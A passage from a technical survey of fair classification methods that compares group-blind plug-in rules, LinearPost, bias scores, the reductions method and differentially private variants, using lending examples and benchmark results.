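There may even be no suitable λ. As λ grows without limit, the rule approves exactly those applicants whose estimated φ is negative. If many of the signs are wrong, this extreme rule can still have too large a gap. Hou and Zhang's fairness guarantee therefore requires a larger δ for a group-blind lender, at least

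2ε_cal + E[ |φ(X)| · 1{φ and its estimate differ in sign} ]

The second term is 0.011 in the example and zero for a group-aware lender. The guarantee otherwise has the same form as before. The lender counts approvals using the true groups in its calibration sample, so inaccurate group predictions do not distort the measured gap.

### How the multiplier can grow like 1/δ

A group-blind lender can need a λ of order 1/δ when the features predict group membership poorly. In the running example under demographic parity, a group-aware lender needs a λ of at most 0.1.

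Suppose a lender knows which of two types of phone each applicant uses, and half the applicants use each type. Class probabilities are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 among users of the first type and from 0 to 0.5 among users of the second. The group shares are still 0.9 and 0.1, and users of the first type are only slightly more likely to be in group 1. The table shows two such populations. In both, the lender has to halve the unconstrained rule's gap.

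| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in group 1, by type of phone | 91.8% and 88.2% | 90.36% and 89.64% |
| Gap of the unconstrained rule | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Allowed gap δ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| λ | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Extra errors per 10,000 | 312 | 312 |
| Change in threshold from an error of 0.01 in ρ_1 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

In both populations, the lender must refuse the weakest quarter of first-type users and approve the strongest quarter of second-type users. It changes a quarter of all its decisions because each change affects the two groups almost equally. In population 2, this removes only one percentage point of the gap, so the loss per unit of gap removed is five times as high as in population 1. In both populations, λ = 1/(16δ).

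A large λ also magnifies estimation errors. In population 2, an error of one percentage point in the group probability moves an applicant's threshold by 0.35. A safety margin also adds more errors when λ is large. In population 1, leaving one point of the allowed gap unused adds about 140 errors per 10,000, compared with only three for a group-aware lender in the running example with the same δ.

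Such large multipliers arise only in a narrow range of cases. If the features carry little information about group, the unconstrained gap is also small, so λ becomes large only when the lender demands an even smaller gap. Few lenders would change a quarter of their decisions to reduce a gap from two points to one.

### Upper and lower bounds

Hou and Zhang's upper bound for group-blind equal opportunity shows how λ affects each source of error. With n calibration records and ñ training records, the excess risk of their method is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

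|λ| n^(−1/2) + ( |λ| ñ^(−β_A/(2β_A+d)) )^(1+γ) + ( (1 + |λ|) ñ^(−β/(2β+d)) )^(1+γ)

The first term comes from the safety margin. The second comes from predicting group membership and depends on β_A, the smoothness of ρ_{1|1}. The third comes from estimating η, whose smoothness is β. The third term includes λ because φ contains η under equal opportunity.

If |λ| is at least 1, the first term prevents the bound from shrinking faster than 1/√n, even when very few applicants are near the threshold. The bound for a group-aware lender has no second term.

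The lower bound has the same three terms, except that the total number of records N replaces n and ñ, and the first term has the smaller of N^(−1/2) and δ. It applies to every group-blind method that meets the limit with the required probability. The two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors when the two samples are of similar size and δ is at least of order N^(−1/2).

Hou and Zhang prove the first term with two populations that work like A and C in the previous section. The difference is that every group-blind classifier's gap changes by the same proportion from one population to the other.

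When λ grows like 1/δ, the lower bound on average excess risk contains the terms N^(−1/2)/δ and (N^(−β_A/(2β_A+d))/δ)^(1+γ), capped at a constant. The excess risk therefore may not shrink at all if δ is no larger than the typical error in the group predictions. With two features and β_A = 1, that error is of order N^(−1/4), or 0.1 for 10,000 records. Ignoring constants, a limit of δ = 0.05 exceeds the error only with more than 160,000 records, and a limit of 0.01 only with more than 100 million. For a group-aware lender, the corresponding error is of order 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 records.

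A stricter constraint makes learning harder, even though fewer classifiers satisfy it. Hou and Zhang attribute this to the larger λ that a stricter constraint brings. With a larger λ, each unit of the allowed gap left unused adds more excess risk, and 2η − 1 − λφ varies more sharply with the features, so the decision boundary is harder to estimate.

These bounds compare the lender with the best group-blind rule, so they leave out part of the error that comes from being group-blind. In the score-only example, a lender with zero excess risk still makes 155 more errors per 10,000 than the best group-aware rule.

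### LinearPost

Hou and Zhang's method requires knowing the group of everyone in the calibration sample, but LinearPost, which Xian and Zhao present in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, requires only their features. The lender first trains one model to predict repayment and another to predict group membership. It then treats the predicted group probabilities as correct and solves a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

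For two groups under demographic parity, let π(x) be the probability of approving an applicant with features x. The program chooses π(x) between 0 and 1, together with a central acceptance rate q, to

minimize E[(1 − 2η(X)) π(X)]

subject to | E[ρ_a(X) π(X)]/p_a − q | ≤ δ/2 for each group a

If every group's acceptance rate is within δ/2 of the same center, any two rates are within δ of each other, so the program needs one constraint per group instead of one per pair of groups. The dual program gives each constraint a multiplier that measures the value of relaxing it. These multipliers determine the group thresholds, and the lender gives each applicant the average of those thresholds, weighted by the applicant's predicted group probabilities. With more than two outcomes, the same method chooses the one with the lowest sum of expected error and fairness penalty. Adding a little random noise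 to the estimated risks breaks ties.

Xian and Zhao bound separately the effects of errors in the two models, assuming an unlimited sample for solving the program. If only the class probabilities are wrong, the excess risk is at most twice their average absolute error, as in the classical bound, and the constraint still holds. If only the group predictions are wrong, the relevant error is

ε_g = max over groups of E| ρ̂_a(X)/E[ρ̂_a(X)] − ρ_a(X)/E[ρ_a(X)] |

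The true gap is then at most δ + ε_g, and the excess risk is at most of order ε_g/(δ + ε_g). In the running example, if the group probabilities have an average error of 0.01 but their averages are correct, ε_g is 0.1 because group 0 has a share of only 0.1. The bound therefore allows a gap ten percentage points above the limit. For δ = 0.05, the bound on excess risk is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the excess risk.

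Xian and Zhao show by example that the dependence on δ is real. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and one yes-or-no feature perfectly predicts who repays. The feature is present in 51% of people in group 1 and 49% in group 0. If δ = 0.02, a lender that approves exactly the people with the feature makes no errors and satisfies the constraint.

Now suppose the group predictor overestimates the difference, giving shares of 53% and 47%. LinearPost calculates a gap of six points and reduces it to two by making the decisions much less dependent on the feature. The error rate rises from zero to 33%, although each predicted group probability is off by only two percentage points. A lender with enough calibration records that include groups could count approvals directly and see that the gap was only two points. But counting does not remove the difficulty in general, since Hou and Zhang's lower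 bound shows that every method has a 1/δ dependence for some populations.

A finite sample causes a similar loss. With N unlabeled records, the excess risk bound contains a term of order 1/(δ p_min √N), where p_min is the smallest group share. Stricter limits and smaller groups therefore both worsen the bound, and their effects multiply.

### Why multicalibration is enough for fairness

Xian and Zhao prove that the constraint holds in the large-sample limit if the group predictor is multicalibrated, even if it is inaccurate for some applicants. With a calibrated predictor, 70% of the applicants assigned a 70% chance of being in group 1 are in that group, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration requires this within each of many subsets of applicants. Here, each subset consists of applicants with the same repayment score and the same predicted group probabilities.

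Suppose a predictor gives each of 200 applicants a 70% chance of being in group 1. Half have a repayment score of 0.3 and half have 0.8.

| | Applicants | Predicted in group 1 | Actually in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Score 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Both | 200 | 140 | 140 |

The predictor is calibrated over all 200 people, but a lender that approves only those with a score of 0.8 would estimate that it had approved 30 people from group 0 when it had actually approved 10. A multicalibrated predictor would assign 50% to the first hundred and 90% to the second. It still would not identify which individuals were in which group, but LinearPost treats everyone in a subset alike, so the errors within each subset cancel when the lender calculates acceptance rates.

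If multicalibration holds only approximately, the true gap exceeds δ by at most the sum of the calibration errors over the subsets, measured relative to group size.

This guarantee covers fairness but not accuracy. In the score-only example, a predictor that uses only the score and assigns group probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 is multicalibrated. It leads to the rule with 200 extra errors, even if address and occupation could have revealed everyone's group.

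Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. Crossing 20 bands of repayment scores with 20 bands of predicted group probabilities gives 400 subsets. In a sample of 10,000 people, each subset contains an average of 25 people, two or three of them in group 0.

In their experiments, Xian and Zhao used standard calibration methods that do not guarantee multicalibration. Calibration often improved fairness, accuracy or both, but not for every data set, model or fairness criterion. Giving the predictor the true group generally improved accuracy and usually allowed a smaller gap.

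### Bias scores

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start with the unconstrained decision and ask whether to reverse it. They give each applicant a bias score. In the notation used here, the score for a single constraint is the reduction in the gap from reversing the decision, divided by the added risk of an error:

φ(x) · sign(2η(x) − 1) / |2η(x) − 1|

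The fair optimal rule reverses the decision when the bias score is above 1/λ. The bias score is therefore the inverse of the quantity used in the original derivation of λ, the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed. In the score-only example at exact parity, 1/λ is 10. An applicant with a repayment score of 0.1 has a bias score of 10/0.8 = 12.5, so the lender reverses the refusal. An applicant with a repayment score of 0.4 has a bias score of zero and stays refused.

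With several constraints, the rule uses a weighted combination of several bias scores. Chen and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms other methods on two tabular data sets and one of celebrity photographs, without using group membership at decision time. The method chooses the weights by grid search on labeled data that includes groups, so a poor group predictor mainly reduces accuracy. According to Hou and Zhang, however, the method guarantees the fairness limit only as the sample grows, which fits its results in their simulation.

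The grid also limits the method in practice, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Xian and Zhao capped the search at 5,000 points in their comparison. They found that bias scores could reach smaller gaps than LinearPost but took much longer.

*Fairness Theatre* applies bias scores to the school systems to minimize disparity, not to maximize accuracy under a disparity limit. It tries 100 thresholds and, among those with an accuracy of at least 70%, chooses the one with the smallest disparity. This does not by itself ensure that the disparity is below any particular limit.

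### Several sensitive features

A lender may have to consider sex, race and age together without using any of them in its decisions. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Yang, Huang and Chang treat each full combination as a separate group and compare its acceptance rate with the overall rate. If p_m is the share of group m and ρ_m(x) is the applicant's probability of belonging to it, their demographic parity rule simplifies to

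η(x) > 1/2 + Σ_m λ_m ( ρ_m(x)/p_m − 1 )

Each term contains the ratio of an applicant's probability of being in a group to that group's share of the population, p_m. If only one group has a nonzero multiplier, say −0.02, an applicant who is twice as likely as average to belong to it gets a threshold of 0.48. Dividing by p_m magnifies prediction errors for rare groups. If a group's share is 0.1%, an error of 0.001 in the predicted probability changes the ratio by 1.

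Yang, Huang and Chang also derive the optimal rule for two constraints that most earlier theory left out. One limits the ratio of each group's acceptance rate to the overall rate, and the other requires similar error rates across groups. Both lead to a threshold that depends on the group probabilities in the same way.

Their theorems describe the optimal rule but do not bound the error or the gap for a finite sample. In the experiments, they search for each multiplier between −1 and 1. With ten groups and 20 values per multiplier, a full search would cover about ten trillion combinations. The range can also be too narrow, since population 2 in the phone example needs multipliers of about 3 and −3 on their scale.

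They report that their method balances accuracy and fairness better than LinearPost and bias scores in most comparisons, especially for group-blind decisions. Xian and Zhao likewise found LinearPost better than its competitors in most cases. Each team tuned and tested its own method, so these results do not establish a general ranking.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how they measure the gap, which determines how much they rely on the group predictor.

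| Method | Data for setting the multipliers | Fairness guarantee | Demands on the group predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhang | Features and groups; labels too for equal opportunity | Gap within δ with a chosen probability | Signs of φ mostly right; small errors for every applicant if accuracy is to be near the optimum |
| LinearPost | Features only | Gap within δ, plus calibration and sampling errors | Multicalibrated for fairness; accurate on average for accuracy |
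| Bias scores | Features, groups and labels | Gap within δ as the sample grows | Accurate if the rule is to be near the optimum |
| Yang, Huang and Chang | Features, groups and labels | Optimal rule if all probabilities are known; no finite-sample bound | Accurate for every combination of groups |

A lender whose past records include applicants' groups has good reason to count approvals directly. Without such records, the lender can calibrate only LinearPost among the four methods, using a group predictor trained on other people's data. That predictor may be multicalibrated for the population it was trained on but not for the lender's applicants, and the lender would need some applicants with known groups to check.

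## If the probability estimates are poor, is it better to train under the constraint?

Most of the guarantees so far require the estimated class probabilities to approach the true ones. If the lender fits the wrong kind of model, the estimates never will, however many records it has. Suppose the lender has one feature x, such as age rescaled to run evenly from −1 to 1, and people in the middle of the range are the most likely to repay. Let η_1(x) = 1 − 0.8|x| and η_0(x) = 0.8 − 0.8|x|, so that the class probabilities have the same distribution in each group as in the running example. The lender fits a straight line to each group's repayments. Because the true curves are symmetric, both lines are flat, at 0.6 for everyone in group 1 and 0.4 for everyone in group 0.

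Refitting the multiplier still achieves demographic parity. With these estimates, the refitted rule approves everyone, so the gap is zero. But its error rate is 42%, compared with 29.2% for the fair optimal rule, and more data will not lower it. Under equal opportunity, a permanent error in the probabilities can also leave a permanent gap, unless the lender counts approvals among people who actually repaid.

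The lender could instead skip the probabilities and search directly for the cutoffs in x, one for each group, that give the lowest error rate while keeping acceptance rates equal. The best pair refuses the fifth of each group with the lowest x and has an error rate of 35.6%. Choosing the cutoffs under the constraint recovers half of the lost accuracy, even though a cutoff in x is as crude as a straight line.

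### Where correcting afterwards fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which the loss is much larger. Their constraint is equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same approval rate among repayers and the same approval rate among defaulters. In one version of their population, half of all applicants repay, with rates of 90% in group 1 and 10% in group 0. A yes-or-no feature matches the repayment label for 80% of applicants and is independent of group membership given that label.

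The most accurate unconstrained rule approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error rate of 10%. If the lender keeps only those decisions and tries to correct them, the only information it has is group membership. To satisfy equalized odds, it must then approve the same share of each group, which gives an error rate of 50%. Approving everyone who has the feature would also satisfy equalized odds, with an error rate of 20%.

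This first example does not count against plug-in rules, because the class probabilities contain information that is lost in the decisions. In group 1, the probability is 0.97 with the feature and 0.69 without it. In group 0, it is 0.31 with the feature and 0.03 without it. A threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 gives the 20% rule.

Their second example does apply to plug-in rules. The lender now fits a linear model that may use only one input. Least squares selects group membership, the slightly better predictor, so it estimates 0.9 for everyone in group 1 and 0.1 for everyone in group 0. No choice of thresholds can recover the information in the unused feature, so the corrected rule again has an error rate of 50%. A model trained under the constraint would use the feature instead. The same happens if the lender limits the total size of the coefficients, a common way to prevent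 overfitting.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a learner has to take fairness into account during training. But the example depends on using one model for both groups, which picks the group variable instead of the feature. If a lender fitted a separate one-input model in each group, there would be no group variable to pick, so each model would use the feature and thresholds would again give the 20% rule.

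### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a widely used way to train under the constraint. The method starts from the penalized objective used to derive the fair optimal rule. For a fixed λ, minimizing that objective on the training records is an ordinary classification problem in which each record has its own weight. In the running example, with demographic parity and λ = 0.036, mistakes have the following weights.

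| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a repayer | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Approving a defaulter | 1.04 | 0.64 |

As explained earlier, costs in these ratios lead to the plug-in thresholds of 0.52 and 0.32, so the two approaches give the same rule when the model is unrestricted. They differ when the lender uses only a certain class of models, such as linear ones. The plug-in method then fits the best probabilities within the class and adjusts the thresholds afterward, while the reductions method searches the class for the best fair decisions.

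The lender doesn't know λ in advance, so it trains many times with different penalties. One version of the algorithm, exponentiated gradient, produces a random mixture of the classifiers trained along the way. The other searches a grid of multipliers and keeps a single classifier. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fair training with imbalanced data, recommends the grid for large models because using the mixture means storing every intermediate model. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which summarizes bias mitigation methods, the grid version works with any learner that outputs yes-or-no predictions, and the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound the user sets. The gap can exceed the bound because the bound limits each group's distance from the overall rate, and two groups can lie on opposite sides of it.

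Agarwal and colleagues show that the mixture has the lowest training error in the class subject to the constraint. Chzhen and colleagues describe the method as consistent for both error and fairness, but only if the class has bounded Rademacher complexity, meaning that it cannot fit random labels too well. The guarantee is therefore relative to the best fair rule in the lender's class. In the age example, that rule has an error of 35.6% if the class consists of cutoffs in x, and the method cannot get any closer to 29.2%.

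It also assumes a learner that minimizes the weighted number of errors, whereas most software minimizes a smoother loss. If the lender in the age example ran the reductions method with logistic regression on x, the weights would depend only on group and label, the fitted curves would be flat again, and the error rate would go back to 42%. This problem is hard to avoid in general, because Woodworth and colleagues prove that, under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, finding a nearly optimal and approximately fair linear rule can take exponential time.

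### Retraining and the gap

A classifier trained under a constraint satisfies it on the training records, and a flexible model can do that partly by luck. Woodworth and colleagues construct a class of K rules for which, at least half the time, the constrained classifier has a true gap of at least

3 log((K − 1)/5) / (4m)

where m is the expected number of records in the rarest combination of group and label. With m = 400, that is 2.3 percentage points for a million rules and 4.9 points for a trillion.

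Refitting avoids this problem because the lender adjusts only one or a few numbers on fresh data. The lender can also change the allowed gap later without retraining.

Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by training under the constraint on half of the data and correcting the result on the other half. However complex the class of classifiers, the final gap is at most of order 1/√m for a sample of size m, which is about the smallest gap one could detect with that much data. They also show that removing a gap of α from an existing classifier need not raise its error rate by more than α. If training has already reduced the gap to three points, the correction lowers accuracy by at most three points. The training step has the computational problem described above, so in practice a lender would have to approximate it.

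### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

The constructed examples don't show how often correction fails on real data. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models to find out. Five of their six data sets come from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and tasks such as predicting income or employment. The sixth is a medical survey with 49,075 records. On each data set, they compared 20 methods, with 50 random settings of each. Four were ordinary models: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with five fairness methods, including both versions of the reductions method. The constraint was equalized odds, mainly across four racial groups.

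Cruz and Hardt identified two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually corrected models to exact equality but let the competing methods keep some gap, and they had compared methods built on different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first mistake with a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any allowed gap. They addressed the second with unprocessing, which takes a model trained under a constraint and chooses the group thresholds that minimize its error without the constraint, to show how good the underlying scores are.

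On each data set, they picked the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness. They set its group thresholds on validation data for a series of allowed gaps, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data. With these thresholds, the model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long to fit as plain gradient boosting, while solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

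This is strong evidence for setting group thresholds as the last step, but weaker evidence for training without a constraint, because on three of the five census data sets the most accurate scores came from a model that had used a fairness method. Two of these models used gradient boosting on data from which a preprocessing step had removed correlations with race, and the third used the grid version of the reductions method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes be more accurate simply because they use more computing power.

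They also chose each group's threshold using labels instead of the plug-in formula, which works well as long as the scores rank applicants correctly within each group. A plug-in rule computes both thresholds from one multiplier, so it also needs the probabilities themselves to be about right.

The study provides less evidence about poor estimates than its size suggests, because gradient boosting on a million records of tabular data probably gets close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt offer this as the reason the known counterexamples did not show up. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, their smallest data set, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Their results do show that the choice of model matters a lot. On the income and health insurance data, no model based on logistic regression came near the best trade-offs, with or without a fairness method.

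The age example supports the same conclusion. If the lender adds x² to its regression and refits the multiplier, the error rate falls from 42% to 29.5%, well below the 35.6% of the best cutoffs trained under the constraint. The new curves are still wrong, but they rank applicants correctly within each group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* attributes a related theoretical result to Globus-Harris and colleagues (2023): correction does as well as constrained training over a class of models if the original estimates are multicalibrated with respect to that class. The flat lines don't meet this condition. Among people in group 1 with x below −0.6, the lender estimates that 60% repay, but only 36% do.

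Xian and Zhao's own experiments in that paper gave results a little more favorable to constrained training. They compared group-blind decisions from LinearPost, the reductions method and adversarial training, in which a second network tries to recover the group from the first network's internal features. Constrained training was sometimes more accurate, but in most cases it could not reach the smallest gaps, particularly with more than two classes. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. The constrained methods also trained on the records that LinearPost set aside for correction, which doubled their training data on the Adult data set and may explain some of their accuracy.

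### Two benchmarks

Chzhen and colleagues tested their equal opportunity procedure on five standard data sets: Arrhythmia (heart disease), COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (income), German (credit) and Drug (drug use). Their closest competitor was Donini and colleagues' method, which trains a support vector machine under the constraint. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 30 random splits, except for Adult, which has a fixed test set.

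| Data set | Constrained SVM: accuracy | Gap | SVM, plug-in: accuracy | Gap | Random forest, plug-in: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Adult | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| German | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
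| Drug | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |

When both approaches use the same kind of model, they perform about equally well. Constrained training is one or two points more accurate on four of the data sets, and neither method has consistently smaller gaps. With linear support vector machines, the advantage of constrained training grows to four points on Arrhythmia and three on COMPAS, although it is two points less accurate on Adult. This is roughly consistent with Woodworth and colleagues' argument about more restricted model classes, but only the COMPAS difference is large compared with the spread. An older constrained linear method, by Zafar and colleagues, was less accurate than the plug-in linear support vector machine on all five data sets.

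The random forest, which Donini and colleagues' method cannot easily constrain, was two to four points more accurate than the constrained machine in every case. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the fairness method with that of the model, the mistake Cruz and Hardt warn about. Still, the plug-in approach can use the best available model, which is a real advantage. Without correction, the forest's gaps ranged from 0.09 to 0.29, and removing most of them reduced accuracy by one to three points.

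Some of these data sets are too small to settle the question. German has 1,000 records, so each test set has 300. Even if 200 of those people repaid, split equally between the groups, a perfectly fair classifier that approved 90% of them would show an average absolute gap of about 3.4 points from sampling alone, so reported gaps of two to five points are hard to distinguish from zero. Cruz and Hardt refused to use either German or COMPAS. The German records date from 1973 to 1975, and a person's sex cannot be reliably determined from them. Other researchers have found serious measurement problems in COMPAS.

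Chzhen and colleagues also checked whether unlabeled data helps. They trained a random forest on a tenth of the records, then calibrated it using up to another eight tenths without labels. The gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05 on COMPAS and from 0.06 to 0.04 on Adult. Accuracy also rose, by three points on COMPAS and one point on Adult, though the standard deviations were one to three points.

The other benchmark uses demographic parity on the Adult data, where Zeng and colleagues ran FairBayes-DDP+ 1,000 times. With a target gap of zero, it reached an average accuracy of 0.791 and an average gap of 0.008. Allowing a gap of 0.14 raised the accuracy only to 0.808, so coming close to parity lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The average gap stayed within 0.008 of every target they tried, from 0 to 0.14. Zeng and colleagues report that FairBayes-DDP+ balanced accuracy and fairness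 better than the other methods they tested on these data.

### Noise added on purpose

A lender may also deliberately make its estimates less accurate to protect the privacy of the people in its records. A method is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^b, apart from a small probability of leakage. A smaller b means stricter privacy and requires more noise. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) analyzes a plug-in classifier constrained to satisfy demographic parity, for S lenders who each have N records and share only noisy summaries.

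Each lender adds random noise to its group shares and to the curves from which it estimates class probabilities. The multiplier λ is harder to protect, because the lenders have to measure the gap at many candidate values, and adding fresh noise each time would soon obscure the data. Instead, they count how many applicants' decisions change within each of a set of nested intervals of λ. One person's record affects only one interval at each level of nesting, so they need much less noise. A single lender can more simply add the same random number to the measured gap at every λ.

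Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the fairness-aware excess risk is at most the sum of four terms. The last two apply only when the constraint binds. The numbers ignore constants and are for one lender with 10,000 records, β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 1.

| Source of loss | Term | b = 1 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating probabilities | (SN)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
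| Privacy noise in the probabilities | (SN²b²)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)) | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Estimating thresholds | (SN)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Privacy noise in the thresholds | (SN²b²)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

As privacy gets stricter and b falls, privacy noise exceeds ordinary estimation error in the probabilities before it does in the thresholds. For a single lender, the crossover is at N^(−β/(2β+d)) for the probabilities, which is 0.1 here, and at 1/√N, or 0.01, for the thresholds. If S lenders share the same total number of records, both crossovers rise by a factor of √S, because each lender has to protect individuals within a smaller dataset. In a simulation with 7,200 records divided among one to five lenders, Xue and Yu found that the error rate rose with the number of lenders.

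For a single lender, the true disparity is at most δ plus terms of order 1/√N and 1/(Nb), up to logarithms. Error in the estimated class probabilities does not enter this bound, because the lender measures disparity on separate calibration data. With several lenders, they can check only a grid of multipliers, and the bound then includes the error in the probabilities, raised to the power γ.

Privacy can add substantial noise to a single lender's gap even at b = 1, although the rates alone suggest that it hardly matters unless b is below about 0.01. Suppose the lender in the running example uses 5,000 of its 10,000 records for calibration, 500 of them from group 0. With b = 1 and the leakage probability from Xue and Yu's simulations, the noise added to the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, as large as the sampling error. The noise is inversely proportional to the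 number of people in the smaller group, while the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. If group 0 were 1% of applicants, the noise would be about 23 points and the sampling error seven.

On the Adult and law school admissions data, the private classifiers kept the average gap over 200 runs below its target. They made more errors than the non-private version, and the difference shrank as b grew. For a lender that must comply in each individual case, Xue and Yu suggest aiming below δ by a margin that covers both kinds of error. With a 1% group and b = 1, a margin for 95% confidence would be about 40 points, more than the unconstrained rule's 25-point gap.
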